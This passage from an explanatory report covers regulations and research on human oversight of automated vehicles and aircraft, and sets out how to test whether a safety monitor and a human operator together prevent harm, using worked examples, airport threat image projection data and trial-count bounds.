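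Some of these details may have changed. According to the Council of the EU, amendments to both regulations were on the agenda of the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026.

### The UN regulation for driverless vehicles

At the same meeting, on 24 June, the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The regulation, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls a major step, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply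 it yet.

The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, an organised process for finding and reducing risks. A parallel text for countries under a different treaty requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

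A safety case suits a machine whose problems nobody can list beforehand, but it gives the manufacturer more influence over what counts as enough evidence. If a taxi's safety depends on a remote agent answering within a minute, the safety case ought to include evidence of how long agents take during a power cut, and the regulator has to notice if it is missing. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

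### Remote assistants in the United States

The United States has not joined the treaty behind these numbered regulations and has no federal standard for remote assistance, so most requirements come from the states. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing define a remote operator as someone with the proper licence to drive the vehicle. They also require a communication link, continuous monitoring of the vehicle's status and a training programme. The state proposed a revision in 2025, so the current requirements may differ.

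A separate California law, AB 1777, took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to fit each driverless car with a voice link to a remote person. Emergency officials can also electronically tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. These requirements address the problems of the San Francisco power cut. However, the telephone line will help only if enough people answer it, and the two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, by which time the cars may already be stuck.

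At the federal level, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a bill on remote assistants. The bill would set standards for their location, their qualifications and the network delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. The announcement gave no limits for any of these, and the bill would create no duties unless enacted.

Reporting would probably do the most good of the four subjects, because all the companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. For remote assistance, limiting the total time a car waits for an answer, including during a surge in requests, would be more useful than limiting network delay alone.

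### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that classifies systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 is *human-AI teaming*, which has two forms. In cooperation (2A), the system carries out tasks the person assigns, and the person keeps full authority. In collaboration (2B), the person and the system work on a shared problem and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes, so the person has only partial authority. Level 3 systems act largely or entirely without supervision.

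A system that calculates a diversion route on request would be at Level 2A. If it also proposed a different airport, discussed the choice with the pilot and took over the radio in the meantime, it would be at Level 2B. The pilot would then also have to keep track of who was doing what. EASA's guidance therefore also covers explanations, including how detailed they should be and when the pilot should receive them, given the time available. This is more practical than a general duty to be transparent, but the guidance is not binding. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

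ASTM F3269, an American industry standard from 2017, revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance for aircraft and uses the same idea as the Simplex architecture. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but the complex function, such as a neural network, can remain unverified. The standard does not depend on the pilot understanding the system, so it matters less if the operator is slow or distracted.

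### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, asked what would make a human overseer effective at reducing risk. They propose four conditions, all of which the person must meet:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition.
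- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which requires being awake and able to pay attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their definition vague, and it gives an engineer no threshold to test against. The definition still helps explain why an oversight arrangement fails. A remote agent in San Francisco had causal power over the car on the screen but not over the cars waiting in the queue. The Air France pilots could move the nose of the aircraft, but the stall warning gave them misleading information about the effect.

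Self-control is the condition the law has most trouble securing. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. They conclude that such oversight would be ineffective, and experiments on vigilance suggest that this situation is common. An employer can train this person and give them full authority without solving the problem. Changing the job would help more, for instance by giving the person less to watch and more to do.

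Accountability may make overseers pay closer attention, because they have to justify their decisions. But if the company requires a report after every override and none after an approval, an overseer who suspects an error but can't prove it has a reason to let the machine continue. The company could avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of approvals.

### Legitimising faulty systems

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing from 41 policies he examined that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that requiring human oversight provides little protection, while making a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifting responsibility away from those who chose it. Green would shift the burden of proof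 to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms in decisions such as bail and welfare. Some of his argument applies less well to physical machines, because a crash is easier to observe than an unfair bail decision, and regulators can order a recall. But driver assistance fits his argument closely. A car that sometimes fails to brake for a stationary lorry would be unacceptable as a driverless vehicle, but it can be legal as long as a driver is responsible for watching it, even though people are known to be bad at this kind of monitoring.

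In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447.

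The Tempe crash partly supports her argument. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator was partly to blame because she had been streaming a television show, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment, even though Uber's decisions had also contributed to the crash.

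The four conditions help separate these cases. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If a company's design deprives the operator of one of them, the operator is both less effective and less to blame. An investigator could check each condition before deciding who was at fault.

### What the duties change in practice

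The main reply to Green is that a duty of oversight can force designers to supply the information, time and authority that people lack. Without Regulation 157, a carmaker could hand over control with two seconds' notice and blame the driver. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which people caught a machine's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. Klößner and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues' definition of effective oversight as a reason for designing their drone display around what the operator currently knows.

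This reply works better for some rules than for others. The table compares what each rule requires of the design with what it leaves for the person to do.

| Rule | What the design must provide | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | means to monitor, interpret, override and stop | noticing the problem and deciding in time |
| Regulation 157 | 10 seconds' notice, an availability check, an automatic stop | understanding the traffic before steering |
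| Regulation 171 | warnings for inattention, then a stop | watching the road and knowing when the car will fail |
| Draft Regulation 185 | a safety case and a safety management system | whatever the safety case assigns to remote staff |
| California's AB 1777 | an emergency line, a voice link, a response to area warnings | answering calls and resolving each situation |
| EASA's guidance | a clear division of tasks, timely explanations | keeping track of the shared task |
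| ASTM F3269 | a verified monitor, switch and recovery function | little during the recovery itself |

The reply is most convincing for Regulation 157, which sets a time that an inspector can measure and requires the car to handle the situation if the driver does nothing. It is least convincing for the clause on automation bias, because a provider can comply on paper without changing how anyone behaves. Regulation 171 falls in between, because an inspector can easily check the warnings but not what the driver understands.

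Standards for Article 14 could reduce this weakness by requiring evidence of how well people oversee the system, as Green proposes. For example, a provider that relies on a nurse to catch wrong insulin doses would have to show what share of wrong doses nurses catch at a realistic workload, using the interface it sells. If the share is too low, the provider would have to change the interface or the workload, or stop counting the nurse as a safeguard.

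## How can one test whether monitor and operator together prevent harm?

A provider has to test the monitor, the screen and the nurse together to find out what share of wrong insulin doses nurses catch. The provider can't work out this share from the monitor's accuracy on recorded data, because some errors by a learned component do no harm, some alarms come too late, and a nurse may respond wrongly to a correct alarm.

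### Better accuracy, more collisions

In an invented example, engineers test two detectors on 1,000 recorded moments from drone flights. The camera network makes an error in 100 of them. In 80 of these it misses an object far from the flight path, and in the other 20 it misses one that the drone will hit unless it stops. Any alarm stops the drone in time.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
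| Harmless errors detected | 76 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Dangerous errors detected | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms while the network is right | 18 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 91.3% |
| Collisions that still happen | 12 | 2 |
| Unnecessary stops | 94 | 85 |

Detector A finds more of the network's errors and raises fewer false alarms, so it would score better on the dataset. But with detector B, the drone has ten fewer collisions and makes fewer unnecessary stops, because stopping for a harmless error also counts as unnecessary.

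The rest of the machine can also make up for an error. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines two networks that estimate from camera images how far an aircraft is from a runway's centreline. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made large errors far out on the other side. Both performed satisfactorily when steering a simulated aircraft because the controller tolerated their errors.

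### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole machine. Each is an average over the situations it will meet, weighted by how likely they are:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
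- availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

A monitor's safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored machine. If a collision subtracts one point of safety and an unnecessary stop subtracts one point of progress, detector B has a safety gain of 0.018, a residual hazard of 0.002 and an availability cost of 0.085. Detector A's figures are 0.008, 0.012 and 0.094.

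The result depends heavily on whether engineers count detection errors or accidents. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out between parked cars in front of an automated car. A monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor caught about three quarters of the network's detection errors, and the availability loss measured on that basis was only 0.065. It prevented about four of eight accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

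Some of that loss comes from the scoring. A run ended at the first emergency stop, so one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time, whereas a real car could have set off again. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which made the monitor look better than it would on a road.

False alarms can reduce safety as well as waste time. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was, possibly over a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe zones it rejected, but about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed.

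Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on about 20 of every 100 test images. Three monitors in series checked the aircraft's position, the general appearance of the image and the network's internal activity. Together they rejected about 10 of the 20 images the network got wrong, but also 31 of the 80 it got right. In the thickest simulated fog, the appearance monitor left almost no errors, but only because it rejected about 95% of all images. Forbidding camera-based landings in fog would have nearly the same effect. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

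### Adding the operator

None of these tests included a person. To include one, engineers can estimate the probability that each stage works, given that the earlier stages worked, and multiply these probabilities. The table shows this for 1,000 hazards and four stages, again with invented figures.

| Stage | Probability of success | Hazards handled so far | Overall success if failures at this stage are halved |
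|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in time | 0.95 | 950 | 67.1% |
| Noticing the alert | 0.90 | 855 | 69.0% |
| Correct diagnosis | 0.85 | 727 | 71.2% |
| Action in time | 0.90 | 654 | 69.0% |

The monitor detects 95% of hazards, but the monitor and operator together prevent only about 65% of accidents. Halving the failures in diagnosis raises that share by almost 6 percentage points, more than three times as much as halving the monitor's misses. A company with these figures should improve what it shows the operator before it buys a better monitor.

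The comparison changes if the company can gain the same number of points at any stage. Five more points at any one stage add between 3.4 and 3.8 points to the total, so the cheapest improvement is the best. Changing one stage, for instance by lowering the alarm threshold, can also change how operators respond, so the company has to measure the whole chain again afterwards.

### When fog affects both

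A company may be tempted to take the detection rate from one study and the diagnosis rate from another. This goes wrong when the same cause impairs both. Suppose 20% of hazards in the tests occur in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the hazard | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Operator diagnoses it correctly | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Both succeed | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
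| Both fail | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.024 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.81 for joint success, close to the true 0.82. But this figure doesn't show that the pair fails in nearly two thirds of foggy cases. If half of the hazards in real operation occur in fog, joint success falls to about 0.65.

The error is worse when the operator serves as a backup. Suppose a supervisor who watches continuously can spot the hazard without an alert, with the probabilities in the second row. An accident then requires both the monitor and the supervisor to fail. Multiplying their average failure rates gives 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, but the true figure is about 2.4%, three times as high, because the monitor misses hazards mostly in fog, when the supervisor is also more likely to miss them.

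*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) focuses on this correlation in its analysis of people who read X-ray films for signs of cancer with a computer's help. For drones, the practical remedy is to record the weather, the light and the operator's workload in every test, and to multiply the monitor's and operator's rates only when both were measured under the same conditions.

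### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with injected faults | whether a crash happens without the monitor and not with it | how people respond, and faults nobody thought of |
| Simulator study with people | which link fails, and how long each takes | behaviour after months of uneventful work |
| Planted events in real work | how well staff notice and diagnose on an ordinary day | hazards that the monitor misses or that differ from the planted ones |
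| Incident and near-miss records | real harm, including unexpected causes | how often it happens, unless someone also counts the uneventful trips |

Of the four methods, only simulation can repeat exactly the same scene with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends such comparisons because they show both the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

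Simulator studies include the operator but, like the vigilance experiments, usually present far too many hazards, which probably inflates the detection rate. In a simulated video surveillance experiment, participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but only 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

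Several recent studies described earlier test only part of the chain, so none of them can supply all four of its probabilities. The program that highlights drone icons was tested only with simulated users, and participants in the Coventry experiment with the amber border could not affect what the vehicles did. The underwater robot system AURA comes closest, because its software detected real disturbances and people discussed them with it, but its diagnostic accuracy is still unmeasured.

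Incident records cover the monitor and operator together, but mostly when they fail visibly, so the records don't show how often they fail. Ten recorded near-misses could mean ten failures among twenty hazards or among twenty thousand.

### Planted weapons in airport luggage

Airports have the most experience with planted events. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and record whether the security officer, or screener, reports each one. This method is called *threat image projection*. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags.

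The airport also regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare how well screeners detected planted images and real objects. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But the detection rate for planted images was higher than 79%, so a screener who scores 90% on them would not necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

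Unrealistic images are a likely reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items planted among loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items planted in bags. A drone company would have the same problem if it pasted a tree with the wrong shadows into a camera image, because operators might learn to look for the shadows.

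Researchers can also use planted events to compare working conditions. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used 642,035 planted events to compare noisy checkpoints with a quiet remote room. The odds of detection were about 11% higher in the quiet room. Detection fell slightly the longer a screener had been at the screen, and fell faster when there were more bags per minute. These effects were small compared with the differences between screeners.

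Scoring individuals reliably takes many events. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9 required 481 events on average. A drone operator with one drill per shift would need about five months to complete 100 drills.

The planted items at the airport tested only the screener. Similarly, a drone company that inserts an alert directly into the operator's screen doesn't learn whether the monitor would have raised it. To test both, the company could feed a recorded hazard to a copy of the monitor and send any resulting alert to the operator. If no alert came, the company would count the test as a monitor failure.

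### How many trials are enough?

A test without a single failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, engineers need 3,000 trials without a failure. The simulated taxi runs by He and Schumann took about 3 minutes each, so 3,000 runs would take 150 hours. At that speed, one simulator would need about 17 years to show a rate below one in a million.

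The formula holds only if the trials are independent and run under the conditions of real operation. Three hundred drills with the same operator, or 300 runs in the same patch of fog, count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. Trials run before a software update may also no longer count. Guerin and colleagues warn that results for a monitor apply only to the network and application with which engineers tested it, so replacing the network may mean repeating all the trials.

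Testing with planted or simulated hazards takes much less time than waiting for hazards to occur in ordinary flying. Suppose a drone meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 flight hours, and the company wants to show that it has at most one collision in 100,000 hours. The company would need 300,000 hours of ordinary flying without a collision. If it plants or simulates the hazards instead, it needs to show a failure rate of at most 1% per hazard, which takes 300 trials without a failure. The saving depends on knowing how often hazards occur and on making the test hazards as difficult as real ones, and the airport results show that the second condition is hard to meet.

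### From test results to a safety case

A safety case can use these figures to support a claim about harm with evidence for each link in the chain. If a hazard arises once every 1,000 hours and the chain works 65% of the time, the drone would have a collision about every 2,900 hours. To reduce that to one collision every 100,000 hours, an automatic fallback would have to prevent about 97% of the collisions that the operator fails to prevent. The company would need evidence that the fallback works in those cases, which may be the ones in fog.

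The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the probability that a system fails on a random demand. For a monitor and operator together, each hazard is a demand. Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the complete system as well as its learned components, and using data recorded in operation to estimate how likely the system is to run without failure, for instance over the next hour. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) includes a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle and evaluates its monitor by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

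For every figure, the safety case should give the test conditions, the number of trials, the upper bound on the failure rate and the result that would prove the figure wrong. If the safety case assumes that operators diagnose 85% of alerts correctly and they diagnose only 70% correctly in drills, the company should already have decided whether to slow the drones down, add staff or stop flying.

### What outsiders would need to see

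A regulator or an independent researcher can't check such a case without operational data. For driverless taxis, four kinds would do the most good:

- *Request rates*, with the distance driven and a definition of a request. Companies have refused to disclose them, but without them nobody can tell whether ten wrong answers are many or few.
- *Response times*, including the slowest 1% and the times during surges.
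- *Wrong answers*, including those without consequences. The company has to look for them by having a second person check a random sample of recordings.
- *Overridden advice*, with a later judgement of who was right. If a car rejects 1% of suggestions, the figure could reflect a good safeguard or a car that ignores good advice.

The random sample has to be large. If auditors check 1,000 answers and find no errors, up to 0.3% of all answers could still be wrong by the 3/n rule. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sent one request an hour (an invented rate), up to 216 answers a day could be wrong.
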